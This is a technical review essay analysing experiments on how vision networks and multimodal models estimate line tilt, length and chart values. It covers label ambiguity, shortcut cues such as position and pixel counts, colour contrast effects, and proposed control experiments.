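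| Length in pixels | Side of the start square | Ambiguous pictures | Lowest possible mean error |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20 | 183 | 86% | 78° |
| 30 | 163 | 78% | 70° |
| 40 | 143 | 67% | 60° |
| 50 | 123 | 54% | 48° |
| 60 | 103 | 37% | 33° |
| 70 | 83 | 15% | 14° |
| 80 | 63 | 0.1% | 0.1° |
| 100 | 23 | 0% | 0° |

For set I, where every line is 50 pixels long, the mean error therefore cannot fall below about 48 degrees. Averaging over the lengths in set II gives a minimum of about 33 degrees. In sets III and IV, the margin at the border also includes the line's width, which makes the start square slightly smaller and lowers the minimum to about 31 degrees.

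Bahador doesn't discuss this ambiguity. The calculation assumes that the program worked as the appendix describes and that a line looks identical whichever end the program starts from. It shows how much information the pictures contain about the direction, but not what the network computed from them.

### How well the ambiguity explains the errors

The ambiguity can account for most of the drop in the 75th percentile of the error between sets I and II, even if the network measures tilt no better in set II. On at least half of the ambiguous pictures, the error must be 90 degrees or more. These unavoidable errors occur on about 27 percent of all pictures in set I, but only about 18 percent in set II. Because they affect more than a quarter of set I, the 75th percentile there should be at least 90 degrees. In set II they affect less than a quarter, so the 75th percentile can fall to the much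 smaller errors on other lines.

It would also explain why noise made little difference in set I. Noise makes a line harder to see, but removing the noise doesn't reveal which end was the start.

The mean errors in set IV are close to the floor of 31.4 degrees. Bahador gives the three highest and three lowest colour means, which range from 27.0 to 38.1 degrees, so the other five lie between these two groups. If every colour is equally common, the overall mean is between 30.8 and 33.7 degrees, and causes other than the ambiguity can add at most about 2 degrees.

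Line width has a smaller effect of the same kind. The floor falls from 32.4 degrees for one-pixel lines to 30.5 for five-pixel lines, only because the start square shrinks. Wider lines would therefore have slightly smaller errors even if width did not affect how well the network detects them. For one-pixel lines, the reported mean error is 32.3 degrees in set III, almost at the floor, and 39.5 in set IV, well above it.

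Some of the reported numbers don't fit, however:

- Three colours have means below the floor: white (28.9 degrees), pink (27.3) and orange (27.0). With 10,000 test pictures, each mean would be uncertain by about 2 degrees, so chance could explain white but less easily the other two.
- In set I, the 75th percentile is below 90 degrees at every noise level. With 10,000 test pictures, the expected 27 percent of large errors would be about four standard errors above the 25 percent needed to push it to 90.
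- The median error for the shortest lines is too small for a network that hedges between the two directions.

About 83 percent of lines from 20 to 28 pixels are ambiguous. Even if the network answered all the others correctly, a median error of 30 degrees means it was within 30 degrees of the true direction on about 40 percent of the ambiguous ones. An answer close to one of the two possible directions is right only half the time, so the network must have answered within 30 degrees of one or the other on at least 80 percent of ambiguous pictures.

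The training penalty does not clearly favour this. Bahador doesn't state the threshold of the Huber loss, but if it is 1, a common default, the best answer on an ambiguous picture is halfway between the two directions, 90 degrees from each. The median error for short lines should then be close to 90 degrees. With a much smaller threshold, a wide range of answers between the two directions would have the same expected penalty, so training would favour neither direction.

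All three mismatches would make sense if the pictures contained slightly more information about the line's direction than the appendix implies. For example, drawing software can round the two ends of a line differently, which might hint at where the line started. The published code could also differ from the appendix. The ambiguity explains the size of the mean errors and much of their dependence on length, but it doesn't explain all of the results.

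### Position as the hidden cue

The network identified the direction of the longest lines. Its median error on them was between 1.4 and 2.4 degrees, whereas a network that guessed which end was the start would be about 180 degrees off on half of them. Apart from traces left by the drawing software, only the line's position in the frame indicates its direction. The orientation signals that Mohan and colleagues measured in pretrained ViTs would not be enough, because they are the same for angles 180 degrees apart.

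A simple rule can identify the start of the line from the positions of its ends. The rule measures each end's horizontal and vertical distances from the centre of the picture, keeps the larger of the two, and chooses the end with the smaller value as the start. This is right on every unambiguous picture and on half of the ambiguous ones, which is the best any network can do. A ViT receives the position of each patch, and training encourages it to use that information because it has to report the coordinates of the start and end points.

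A network could even estimate the angle of a long line from the position of its far end, without measuring the tilt. A 96-pixel line starts within about 16 pixels of the centre of the picture, horizontally and vertically, so the direction from the centre to its far end is roughly the labelled angle. Reporting that direction would give a median error of about 4 degrees. For 24-pixel lines, which can start almost anywhere, the same method would be little better than guessing. Its errors would therefore fall with line length much as the reported errors do. The reported medians for long lines are smaller than 4 degrees, so the network probably used the tilt as well, at least to refine its answer.

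Position therefore fits the definition of a shortcut better than length does, since it helps predict the label and the results for long lines suggest that the network relies on it. But with the stars and moons described earlier, the network could have used shape instead of location. Here the task itself is flawed, because an unmarked line has no visible direction. The network can't get the full label from the line's geometry alone and can infer the rest only from the rule used to sample the lines.

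### Why 180 degrees has the lowest error

Bahador reports that the network's error is consistently lowest at 180 degrees and describes this as an advantage for horizontal lines. Such an advantage should make the error just as low at 0 degrees, because both labels describe a horizontal line. A full oblique effect would also produce low errors at 90 and 270 degrees, the two labels for a vertical line. The paper cites a 1972 article on personality types for the oblique effect in humans, but other research supports the effect.

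The way angles are encoded as labels could also explain this. The labels jump from 1 to −1 at 0 degrees, opposite 180. The network can only approximate this jump, so it will give some lines near 0 degrees answers from the middle of the range. At 180 degrees there is no jump, and the label is 0, the middle of the range. A network that defaults to the middle value when its estimate is uncertain will therefore also do best there.

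The ambiguity adds to this effect. A short horizontal line has a label of about 180 degrees if the program drew it to the left. If the program drew it to the right, the label is just above 0 or just below 360, depending on a tilt that may be too small to see. These possible labels are symmetric around 180, so answering 180 minimizes the expected penalty. That answer is right for lines drawn to the left but about 180 degrees off, the largest possible angular error, for lines drawn to the right. For a vertical line, the label is 90 or 270, so the same answer is 90 degrees off either way.

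This last argument assumes that the network hedges, but the medians suggest it seldom did on short lines. The jump in the labels doesn't depend on that assumption. There could also be a real oblique effect, since pretrained networks are often more sensitive near horizontal and vertical. But the low error at 180 degrees is weak evidence for one, because the label code would also produce it.

### Colour and the noise

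The program adds noise to the red, green and blue channels, so a line's visibility depends on how much it stands out in all three. A white line is bright in every channel, but a blue line is bright only in the blue channel and is as dark as the background in the other two, which add only noise.

The table lists the six colours for which Bahador reports both a mean and a median, with the signal summed over the three channels. The appendix gives the code only for red, so the sums assume standard codes for the other colours.

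| Colour | Assumed code (red, green, blue) | Summed signal | Median error | Mean error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| White | 255, 255, 255 | 765 | 4.8° | 28.9° |
| Pink | 255, 192, 203 | 650 | 5.1° | 27.3° |
| Orange | 255, 165, 0 | 420 | 5.3° | 27.0° |
| Green | 0, 255, 0 | 255 | 6.2° | 35.3° |
| Blue | 0, 0, 255 | 255 | 7.2° | 38.1° |
| Purple | 128, 0, 128 | 256 | 7.8° | 37.4° |

The medians rise as the signal falls. The means follow this order less closely, but they depend heavily on how many ambiguous lines of each colour the network happened to get backwards. Weak contrast would also explain why noise did more harm in set IV than in the sets with only white lines.

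Contrast doesn't explain all the differences between colours. Green and blue both have a sum of 255, but their medians differ by a degree. Red has the same sum, but Bahador's analysis groups it with magenta, which has twice the signal, rather than with green. Pretraining may have made the network more sensitive to some channels than to others, which would be a colour bias separate from contrast. Showing such a bias would require comparing colours at equal contrast.

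Bahador also claims that the network groups colours as people do. The evidence comes from clustering the eleven colours by a single number, the 75th percentile of the angle error. This produced four groups: blue with purple, green with teal, magenta with red, and cyan with yellow, white, pink and orange. The first three look natural, but the fourth separates cyan from blue and teal and puts it with orange. Such an analysis would group colours with similar contrast even if the network had no colour categories.

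### Attention heads and bumps in the loss

Bahador also reports that heads 4, 5 and 12 in the network's second layer specialise in detecting edges. The same heads responded to the left, top and right edges in *Mechanistic Interpretability of Fine-Tuned Vision Transformers on Distorted Images* (Bahador, 2025), where a ViT had to locate a chirp, a tone with changing pitch, in a picture of its frequencies over time. Bahador suggests that such heads extract general features whatever the task.

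That is plausible, but LoRA leaves the original weights frozen, so heads that detected edges before fine-tuning probably still do. This doesn't show that the heads matter for estimating the angle. In the chirp study, disabling a head in the first three layers raised the error by only 0.11 percent on average.

The training loss on each set of lines had two bumps, which came earliest in set I and latest in set IV. Bahador interprets them as moments when the network forms new internal circuits, as language models do when they learn to continue repeated patterns. Bahador takes it as confirmation that the correlation between predicted and true properties changed at the same points. But both measures come from the same predictions, so they would change together whatever the cause. The later sets also have more outputs to learn, which could delay the bumps, and the training procedure lowers the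 learning rate when progress stalls.

### Experiments that would decide between the explanations

One test is to rescore the existing models' answers modulo 180 degrees, so that an answer pointing the opposite way counts as correct. If the short-line errors come from reversed directions, most of them should disappear. If the network often answers halfway between the two directions, the errors will remain large, because the halfway answer is perpendicular to the line. Retraining with the doubled-angle code would then show how well the network can measure the tilt.

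Another test is to compare set I with the lines in set II that are about 50 pixels long. The start square is the same for both, so the same share of lines is ambiguous. The errors should be smaller on these set II lines if varying the length helps the network, and about the same if the ambiguity causes the difference between the sets.

Other tests require new pictures and training:

- **Equal start regions.** If lines of every length start in the same central square of 23 pixels, the ambiguous share at 20 pixels falls from 86 to 13 percent, and no line longer than about 33 pixels is ambiguous. The ambiguity account predicts a large improvement for short lines, although they contain no more evidence about their tilt than before.
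- **Random midpoints.** If the program instead picks the line's midpoint at random, from the same region for every length, both directions are equally likely for every line. The errors on long lines should then rise to an average of 90 degrees, unless the drawing software leaves a trace.
- **A marked end.** A dot at the start of each line makes the direction visible. It also allows a cue conflict, in which a long line starts near the border and points towards the centre. If the network's answer is off by 180 degrees, it is relying on position and ignoring the dot.
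- **A shifted label code.** With the jump in the labels at 90 degrees, the lowest error should move to 270 if the code is responsible. An oblique effect would leave it at the horizontal and vertical directions.
- **Equal contrast.** The noise could be adjusted for each colour until a fixed estimator, such as the structure tensor, is equally accurate on all of them. Any differences that remain in the network's errors would point to a colour bias. Comparing the colours in the noise-free pictures of set IV would be a cheaper first check.

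## Line figures and charts with changed width, colour and length

Bahador tested each network on the same kinds of lines it was trained on. In other experiments, researchers train a network on figures drawn in one style, then test it on figures with a different line width, colour or length. Accuracy often collapses, for more than one possible reason.

### Open and closed contours

In *Five Points to Check when Comparing Visual Perception in Humans and Machines*, Funke, Borowski and colleagues (2020) trained ResNet-50, a 50-layer CNN pretrained on ImageNet, to decide whether a contour was closed. Each picture was 256 pixels square and showed a main contour of three to nine straight black segments on a grey background, surrounded by several distractors made of one or two segments at least 32 pixels long. The network classified 99.95 percent of new pictures correctly. People scored 88 percent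 on an easier version in which they chose between two pictures.

The researchers then tested the network on 15 variants of the pictures without further training. It remained accurate when they removed the flankers, added more segments to the contour or made the contour curved, as long as the contour was less than 100 pixels across. Larger contours lowered its accuracy moderately. But when they changed the line width or colour, its accuracy fell almost to chance. People, by contrast, were right 91 percent of the time on white lines.

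The pictures also contained a shortcut. Funke and colleagues found it with BagNet-33, a variant of ResNet-50 that gathers evidence from patches of 33 by 33 pixels and cannot relate distant parts of the picture. BagNet-33 should fail if the task requires following the whole contour, yet it was right almost 90 percent of the time. Only open main contours had a loose end on a segment short enough to fit inside one patch, because the flankers' segments were too long. BagNet-33 could therefore classify a contour as open if it detected a short segment with a loose end, and as closed otherwise.

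ResNet-50 probably did not depend on this cue. In one variant the flankers often had short segments too, which made the cue misleading. BagNet failed on these pictures, but ResNet-50 did well. Networks that learn from the same pictures may therefore use different shortcuts.

### Straight lines of unfamiliar length

Zhang, Wu and Du (2019), in *Challenge of Spatial Cognition for Deep Learning*, trained four CNNs to tell straight lines from bent ones, using 2,400 pictures. All four were nearly perfect on lines of familiar lengths. In an extrapolation test, the networks were trained on lines of medium length and tested on shorter and longer ones, and in an interpolation test, they were trained on short and long lines and tested on those in between. Guessing would give the right answer half the time.

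| Network | Extrapolation, two colours | Interpolation, two colours | Extrapolation, three colours | Interpolation, three colours |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AlexNet | 72.5% | 82.1% | 65.8% | 78.8% |
| VGG-19 | 91.2% | 96.6% | 72.5% | 83.6% |
| ResNet-34 | 82.7% | 95.1% | 78.4% | 80.5% |
| DenseNet-121 | 87.3% | 90.4% | 75.7% | 92.6% |

Some of the extrapolation errors could arise because the same bend is less visible in a shorter line. If a line of length $L$ bends by an angle $\delta$ in the middle, the corner lies $(L/2)\sin(\delta/2)$ away from the straight path between the ends. For a bend of 20 degrees, this is 8.7 pixels in a 100-pixel line but only 1.7 pixels in a 20-pixel line. The published accuracies combine the shorter and longer lines, so we can't tell from them how much of the loss comes from the shorter ones.

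The networks made the interpolation errors because the line lengths were unfamiliar. They had judged both shorter and longer lines almost perfectly, so the lines in between must have contained enough evidence.

Zhang and colleagues also built a detector by hand, using twelve 3-by-3-pixel filters that respond to corners. It classifies a line as bent if the strongest response anywhere exceeds a threshold, so the result doesn't depend on the line's length. They state that it works for any length but give no accuracy figures. Such small filters probably need a sharp bend, because a slightly tilted straight line also has small corners where its pixels form steps.

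When the researchers tried to train the same filters from examples, training failed even when it started close to the solution. They blame gradient descent in general, but they also note that the error of this particular design changes in jumps near the solution, which leaves little useful gradient there. The failure is therefore weak evidence about ordinary CNNs.

### Unfamiliar input or a shortcut

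Every training line in the contour experiment was black, so line colour cannot have been a shortcut. A simpler explanation is that the network did not detect white lines properly. A filter that responds with +1 to a black line on grey responds with −1 to a white line of equal contrast, and ResNet-50, like most CNNs of its time, sets negative responses to zero. Other filters respond to white lines, but the later layers had not learned to use them for this task.

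However, keeping one property constant can turn another into a shortcut. If every training line is 2 pixels wide, the number of line pixels is always twice the length, so a network trained to estimate length could count pixels without finding the ends of the line. It would then estimate a line 4 pixels wide as twice its true length. A network that uses the ends might also fail on the wider line, because its filters don't fit it, but there is no particular reason its estimate would double.

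The direction of the errors can therefore help separate the two explanations, but a drop in accuracy alone cannot. This also applies to the contour task, where a network that calls a contour closed whenever it detects no loose ends would call every contour closed once it could no longer detect the lines. With equal numbers of open and closed contours, it would be right half the time, the same as guessing. For a related reason, Funke and colleagues conclude only that the failures suggest the network solves the task differently from people, not that they prove it has no concept of closedness.

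### Length, direction and angle in simple charts

Research on chart reading has used the same kind of drawings to test networks on length and angle. It builds on 1984 experiments by William Cleveland and Robert McGill, who studied how accurately people read quantities from graphs. They divided graph reading into elementary tasks, such as judging position along a scale, length, direction, angle or area.

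*Evaluating ‘Graphical Perception’ with CNNs* (Haehn, Tompkin and Pfister, 2018) tested four networks on nine of these tasks. The simplest was a multilayer perceptron (MLP), which has no convolutional filters. The others were the CNNs LeNet, VGG19 and Xception. For each task, the researchers generated 60,000 training, 20,000 validation and 20,000 test images, all black and white and 100 pixels square, with a little noise.

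They scored the answers with Cleveland and McGill's measure,

$$\log_2\!\left(|\text{error}| + \tfrac{1}{8}\right)$$

where the error is in percentage points of the range of possible answers. The reported score is the average over the middle half of the errors, which leaves out the largest and smallest quarters. A score of −3 means no error, and each added point roughly doubles a large error. The table converts the scores back into percentage points. The scores for people come from 25 online participants who gave quick estimates, and Poonam, Vázquez and Ropinski (2026), in *Evaluating Graphical Perception Capabilities of Vision Transformers*, list them as numbers.

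| Observer | Length | Direction | Angle |
|---|---|---|---|
| MLP | 3.8 | 25.0 | 24.3 |
| LeNet | 9.0 | 8.3 | 9.9 |
| VGG19, pretrained on photographs | 1.7 | 7.0 | 4.8 |
| VGG19, trained only on the task | 0.8 | 1.8 | 1.5 |
| Xception, pretrained on photographs | 2.9 | 10.9 | 5.9 |
| Xception, trained only on the task | 2.0 | 2.8 | 3.1 |
| People | 11.1 | 13.3 | 9.6 |
| Random guessing | 27.7 | 24.1 | 27.7 |

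The best network was far more accurate than people on all three tasks. For direction, its typical error was 1.8 percent of a full circle, or about 6 degrees. The pretrained networks did worse because the researchers retrained only their last layers. Features learned from photographs evidently contain information about angles, but retraining those layers was not enough to extract it precisely.

Length was easier than angle for every network in the table. This is plausible because an angle depends on two orientations, and the whole figure could also be rotated. Direction also had the wrap-around problem, because Haehn and colleagues coded it as a single number and trained with a squared-error penalty. The score would exclude most of the resulting large errors, because it leaves out the worst quarter.

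### Moving or widening the line

Haehn and colleagues also trained VGG19 on simpler versions of the length task and tested it on more varied ones. In the simplest version, only the line's length changed. The next versions added vertical movement, then horizontal movement, and finally changes in width. The table gives typical errors in percentage points, and each column adds one kind of variation to the column before.

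| Varied in training | Test: length only | Test: + vertical position | Test: + horizontal position | Test: + width |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Length only | 0.5 | 5.7 | 14.6 | 12.5 |
| + vertical position | 0.5 | 0.5 | 9.7 | 10.1 |
| + horizontal position | 0.5 | 0.6 | 0.6 | 9.7 |
| + width | 0.6 | 0.7 | 0.7 | 0.6 |

A network trained on lines in many positions but of only one width had an error of 0.6 points on familiar lines and 9.7 points when the width varied. The larger error is still well below that of guessing and about the same as that of a person's quick estimate. Adding width variation to the training pictures removed the problem with almost no loss of accuracy.

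The network in the first row had obvious shortcuts. If a line never moves, the position of one end gives its length. The network in the third row saw only one width, so the number of black pixels would also have given the length. Haehn and colleagues think that CNNs estimate areas well because their pooling layers can sum over the picture, and the same operation would count a line's pixels. A network that counted pixels should overestimate the length of wide lines and underestimate that of narrow ones. But they report only the size of the errors, not their direction, so unfamiliar width remains an equally good explanation.

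The researchers ran this test for position, length, area and shading, but not for angle or direction. The test therefore shows that changing line width can disrupt length measurements, but not whether it would disrupt angle estimates as much.

### Pie charts against bar charts

Cleveland and McGill found that people judge positions in bar charts almost twice as accurately as angles in pie charts. To compare networks on the same task, Haehn and colleagues drew five values either as bars or as sectors of a pie. The networks had to estimate the four smaller values as fractions of the largest.

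How much worse the networks did on pie charts than on bar charts depended heavily on the network. Averaged over all networks, the typical error was 4.4 points for bars and 9.7 for pies. For VGG19 trained only on the task, it was 2.1 for bars and 2.3 for pies, and the difference was not statistically significant.

These results also do not isolate angle as the cue. In a pie chart of fixed size, a sector's angle, area and arc length all grow in proportion, so a network can read the value from any of them. For example, it could get the right answer by counting the pixels in each sector, without measuring an angle. A test would have to change the radius of some sectors to separate these cues.

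### How the results for bar charts changed

In the 2018 study, CNNs did badly at comparing two marked bars in a ten-bar chart. VGG19's typical error was about 11 points, compared with 2.5 for people. *Generalization of CNNs on Relational Reasoning with Bar Charts* (Cui, Chen and colleagues, 2025) showed that the way the networks were trained caused this. With different settings and a newer training procedure called AdamW, VGG19's error fell below 0.1 points, and even an MLP did better than people.

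In the original version of this task, the marked bars had only ten possible lengths, evenly spaced on a logarithmic scale, so there were at most ten ratios to learn. But the error remained below 0.1 points when Cui and colleagues chose the lengths at random and marked different pairs of bars.

They then tested ResNet152, a CNN with 152 layers, on colour charts with axes and titles. On charts like those in training, its typical error was at most 0.14 points for each of five chart designs. Next they changed one property of the chart at a time:

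- Making the outlines of the bars one pixel thicker or thinner raised the error on one design from about 0.05 to 16 points.
- Darkening the background by 15 steps of lightness raised it to about 16 points on every design.
- Small changes to the bar width or to the position of the dots that marked the bars also caused large errors.
- Moving the title usually made no difference, but on two designs the error rose when the title was far to the left.

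A thicker outline alters the geometry slightly. If the outline grows inwards by half a pixel at each end, the visible insides of bars 20 and 40 pixels long shrink to 19 and 39 pixels, and their ratio changes from 50 to 48.7 percent. A network that measured the insides would be off by 1.3 points, not 16. The changed charts also still contained the information people needed. In a study with 120 participants, people were less accurate than the network on the original charts, but their accuracy depended mainly on the lengths of the bars. Most said they hadn't noticed the other changes.

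Cui and colleagues conclude that the networks had not learned to solve the task correctly. The results support this insofar as the networks did not learn a rule that works for other drawing styles, but they do not show that the outline or the title was a shortcut, because neither predicted the ratio in training.

Two further tests help show what the network used instead. The first used Grad-CAM, a method that highlights the parts of a picture that most influence a network's output. In four of the five designs, the highlighted parts had little to do with the marked bars, though the researchers caution that experts disagree about how reliable such maps are. In the second test, they gave the network an extra input channel that marked the two bars exactly. This made it more robust to changes in colour, but not to changes in the width of the bars or their outlines. The network therefore had trouble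 both finding the right bars and measuring them in an unfamiliar style.

### Vision transformers on the same tasks

Poonam and colleagues repeated the 2018 experiments with three transformers trained from scratch on the same kind of pictures. Swin, which applies attention within small windows and combines them in stages, had typical errors of 1.7 points for angle and 1.4 for direction, close to VGG19's. For angle, a plain ViT had an error of 11 points, and CvT, which adds convolutions to a transformer, had an error of 18. The length results are harder to use because Swin's error is 0.3 points in one of the paper's tables and 3.5 in another.

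Like VGG19, Swin lost accuracy when the test pictures had line widths or positions absent from the training set. Attention across the picture was not enough to make its length estimates independent of drawing style.

The transformers did much worse than people on the chart tasks. Poonam and colleagues infer that such models are unreliable for reading visualisations, but the poor results may reflect the training and the patch size more than a limit of transformers. Swin's error when comparing two bars was about 26 points, no better than guessing, so it had probably learned nothing about the task. Poonam and colleagues trained it with stochastic gradient descent, an older procedure that had also worked poorly for the CNNs in Cui and colleagues' tests. In a separate run with smaller patches, 8 pixels wide, the plain ViT reached an error of 4.3 points on the same task.

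Swin also had nearly identical scores for bars and pies, which suggests that it read neither. The comparison is also unfair to the CNNs, because a column headed "VGG19" contains the 2018 averages over all networks. It therefore lists an error of 9.7 points for pies, although VGG19's own error was 2.3.

*Evaluating 'Graphical Perception' with Multimodal LLMs* (Nguyen, Maeda and colleagues, 2025) used the same tests on general-purpose models with no special training. It tested GPT-4o, two Gemini models and Llama 3.2-Vision, and reported that the models compared bars more accurately than people. This result seems to come from a mix-up of units. The models gave ratios from 0 to 1, while the human errors were in percentage points. The same error scores −2.4 when entered as 0.06 and +2.6 when entered as 6 points. GPT-4o's average error for bars was 0.28, or 28 points, which is far worse than the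 human result.

### Length and tilt inside CLIP

The experiments described so far looked only at models' answers. In *Assessing Graphical Perception of Image Embedding Models using Channel Effectiveness*, Lee, Chang and colleagues (2024) looked at the embedding, the list of numbers into which a model such as CLIP converts a picture. They drew a single line on a white background and changed its length, tilt, curvature or colour in 1,000 small steps. They used a square for area.

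The first test measured how close the embeddings came to lying along a straight line as a property changed, using the share of the variation that a single direction captured. When several properties varied in combination, the scores were around 0.6 for every property except colour saturation, which scored higher. Tilt and lightness scored lowest.

For tilt, a score below 1 is not necessarily a fault. The doubled-angle code described earlier represents orientation perfectly, but it traces half a circle as a line turns from 0 to 90 degrees, so a single direction captures only 84 percent of its variation. CLIP scored lower still, but this measure cannot show how accurately tilt could be recovered. Mohan and colleagues did recover orientation accurately, using linear probes on models that, like CLIP, were trained on captions.

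Lee and colleagues also measured how far the embedding moved at each step:

- **Length:** The embedding changed most when the line was short. It also had three or four peaks along the range, as if CLIP sorted lines into a few rough groups.
- **Tilt:** The changes were largest near 0, 45 and 90 degrees.
- **Area:** There were several small peaks but no clear groups.
- **Colour:** Lightness had an extreme peak at 100 percent, and saturation had one near zero.

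The peak in lightness occurs because a line at 100 percent lightness is white and disappears into the background. The peaks in tilt could also come partly from how the lines are drawn, since a horizontal line has clean edges and a slight tilt breaks them into steps. Comparing the embedding differences with the raw pixel differences would show how much CLIP adds. If peaks remain after accounting for the pixel differences, they could bias a model's tilt estimates even if the model uses no shortcut, as uneven precision probably did in AlexNet.

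The researchers compared CLIP's ranking of the properties with the usual human ranking of length, then tilt, then area. But the human ranking depends on how the marks are drawn. *Revisiting Channel Effectiveness* (Lee, Park and colleagues, 2026) tested 105 people on isolated marks, without axes or neighbouring bars. Participants judged tilt about as accurately as the position of a point on a line. They were less accurate for the length of a line that grew from its centre in both directions, and tended to overestimate it. A model whose ranking differs from the usual human one may therefore differ from people only when the marks are drawn in certain ways.

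### GPT-5.5 and Stevens's power law

Yang and Chen (2026), in *A Stevens's Power Law Check-up of GPT-5.5's Implicit Reading of Visual Encoding*, tested how the numbers that a vision-language model gives grow with the size of what it sees. They used a method that the psychologist S. S. Stevens developed for people. An observer assigns a number to a first stimulus and then rates others in proportion to it. Stevens found that the answers $\psi$ usually follow a power of the stimulus's physical size $I$:

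$$\psi = k\,I^{\alpha}$$

The constant $k$ depends on the observer's choice of scale, while the exponent $\alpha$ describes how the answers grow with the stimulus. If $\alpha$ is 1, doubling a line's length doubles the answer. If $\alpha$ is 0.5, doubling the length multiplies the answer by only 1.41. Plotting the logarithm of the ratio between answers against the logarithm of the ratio between stimuli gives a straight line with slope $\alpha$.

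For each of twelve visual properties, GPT-5.5 received 48 pairs of pictures, each pair in a new conversation. It gave a number for the reference picture, then one for the second picture on the same scale. The exponents relating its answers to the actual values were between 0.985 and 1.001 for length, area and angle. For lightness the exponent was about 0.88, so doubling the lightness multiplied the answer by about 1.84. Length had the smallest errors, followed by area, angle and slope.

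Individual answers can be inaccurate even when the exponent is near 1, because random errors can cancel out in the fit. The analysis of angles was also lenient, because when GPT-5.5 reported the outside of the angle, Yang and Chen replaced its answer $r$ with $360^\circ - r$ if that was closer to the truth. One arm of the angle always pointed to the right, and arcs connected the two arms. The model could therefore have estimated the angle from the direction of the other arm or the length of the arcs, without comparing the orientations of the two arms.

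Slope is the property closest to the tilt of a line. Yang and Chen drew a line inside an L-shaped frame, at between 1 and 89 degrees. They left slope out of the power-law fit and ranked it only by error, after converting the angles to slopes with the tangent. This conversion makes errors on steep lines look large. A line at 88 degrees has a slope of 28.6 and one at 87 degrees has a slope of 19.1, so estimating 87 degrees instead of 88 lowers the slope by a third. Slope ranked fifth, but this makes its rank hard to compare with those of the other properties.

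The length test does not remove the pixel-counting cue. Every line was vertical, black and 4 pixels wide, so its number of black pixels was always four times its length. A model that compared amounts of black would also produce an exponent of 1. If the reference were 4 pixels wide and the second line were equally long but 8 pixels wide, a model that measures length should give both lines the same number, while one that compares amounts of black should give the second line twice the reference's number.

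## When colour or another property predicts the answer as well as orientation does

In most of the experiments so far, any shortcut got into the pictures by accident. Other researchers deliberately make colour, size or texture predict the right answer during training, then break the link and check which property the network was using.

### Four cues that all predict the label

In *Which Shortcut Cues Will DNNs Choose?*, Scimeca, Oh and colleagues (2021) adapted the Wisconsin Card Sorting Test, a clinical test of how flexibly people switch between rules for sorting cards. They called their version for machine learners WCST-ML. For its images, they added colour to DSprites, a collection of pictures, each 64 pixels square, that show simple shapes on a black background.

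They divided colour, scale, shape and orientation into three groups each and numbered the groups from 1 to 3. In every training picture, the four numbers are the same, and that number is the label. For example, every picture labelled 1 might show a small red square in the first range of orientations, and every picture labelled 2 a medium green ellipse in the second range. A network can get every training picture right by using any one of the four cues. Position varies independently of the label, so it can't be used to predict the label.

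The test pictures contain all 3⁴ = 81 combinations, only three of which occurred in training. For each cue, the researchers measure how often the network's answer matches that cue's number. A network that uses only colour scores 100 percent for colour and 33.3 percent for orientation, because the two numbers are equal in a third of the combinations.

Scimeca and colleagues trained a fully connected network, a 20-layer CNN (ResNet20) and a small ViT, each from ten random starting points. All three scored close to 100 percent for colour. The fully connected network and the ViT scored at the 33.3 percent floor for the other cues, while ResNet20 also made some use of scale, less of shape and least of orientation. When the researchers removed colour as a cue, scale took its place and the order of the rest stayed the same.

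The test can only detect cues that the experimenter has labelled. A second version used photographs of faces, and age, gender and ethnicity all predicted the correct answer in training. None of them fully explained the networks' answers, so the photographs probably contained another cue that nobody had labelled.

### Why colour comes first and orientation last

Scimeca and colleagues explain the order by the complexity of the cues. The *Kolmogorov complexity* of a string is the length of the shortest program that produces it. They define a cue's complexity as that of the simplest function that assigns the right labels. Nobody can compute this exactly, so they estimated it by training ResNet20s of different widths on one cue at a time and finding the smallest network with a training error below 1 percent. Colour needed about 1,200 parameters, scale 4,600 and shape 17,600, while 273,000 were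 not enough for orientation.

The link between complexity and preference comes from earlier theoretical work on networks with randomly chosen weights. The probability $p(f)$ that such a network computes a function $f$ has an approximate upper limit,

$$p(f) \lesssim 2^{-aK(f)+b}$$

where $K(f)$ is the function's complexity and $a$ and $b$ are constants. If $a$ is 1, each additional bit of complexity halves the limit. Settings of the weights that implement a complex rule should therefore be rare, and training should be more likely to end at one of the many settings that implement a simple rule.

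Two experiments support the idea that colour solutions are more abundant. In one, the researchers trained networks to use a particular cue by labelling all combinations of cue values according to that cue. They then shifted the weights by random amounts and retrained the networks on pictures in which all cues agreed. The colour networks still used colour after large shifts. The others increasingly switched to colour as the shifts grew, and the orientation networks switched after the smallest shifts. In the other experiment, the researchers found a path through weight space from a colour network to an orientation network, along which every network fitted the training pictures. Most networks on the path used colour, and only those near the orientation end used orientation.

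This explanation is incomplete. The number of parameters a ResNet20 needs for a cue measures how hard the cue is for that kind of network, and networks might learn easy cues sooner regardless of how many solutions exist for each. The formula applies to random weights, not to weights found by gradient descent, and it limits how common complex functions can be without guaranteeing that any particular simple function is common. The two measures also disagree in the middle of the ranking. Scale is simpler than shape by parameter count, but the shape networks withstood larger shifts.

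Orientation may also be harder to identify in these pictures than in a picture of a line. Scimeca and colleagues gave a square the same orientation label after a quarter turn because it looks the same, but an ellipse looks different. A network therefore probably has to recognise the shape before it can assign the label, which isn't necessary for a line. The experiment is good evidence that networks rely on colour over orientation when both are perfect cues, but they might rely on orientation more, relative to scale or shape, if the pictures showed lines.

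### Predictivity and availability

In WCST-ML every cue is equally reliable. Hermann, Mobahi and colleagues (2023) varied a feature's reliability separately from how easily a network can extract it from the input. In *On the Foundations of Shortcut Learning*, they call ease of extraction *availability* and reliability *predictivity*, which they define as the probability that the feature alone gives the right label.

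Their simplest data have two classes, +1 and −1, and two features. The *core* feature $z_c$ has a predictivity of 0.9. The *shortcut* feature $z_s$ is no more predictive than that and usually less, but more available. The network doesn't receive the two numbers directly. Each feature is multiplied by an amplification $\alpha$ and spread over 100 inputs along its own random direction $w$:

$$x = \alpha_s z_s w_s + \alpha_c z_c w_c$$

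Raising $\alpha_s$ makes the shortcut stand out more without making it any more reliable.

To measure what a trained network uses, the researchers give it 900 test inputs that cover all combinations of the two features evenly. With answers $\hat y$ of +1 or −1, their measure of reliance is equivalent to

$$\text{reliance} = \big|\operatorname{mean}(\hat y\,\operatorname{sign} z_s)\big| - \big|\operatorname{mean}(\hat y\,\operatorname{sign} z_c)\big|$$

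Reliance on the shortcut is 1 for a network that uses only the shortcut, −1 for one that uses only the core feature, and 0 for one that uses both equally. Some reliance can be justified because the shortcut carries information, so the researchers subtract the reliance of the best possible classifier and call the difference the *shortcut bias*. If the shortcut has a predictivity of 0.85 and the features have a correlation of 0.6 within each class, as in several of their tests, the best classifier weights the core feature about 2.5 times as heavily as the shortcut.

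When both features had a predictivity of 0.9, the networks relied more on the available one. With enough amplification, they relied more on that feature even when it was less predictive. The bias grew with the number of layers and was larger in nonlinear networks than in linear ones.

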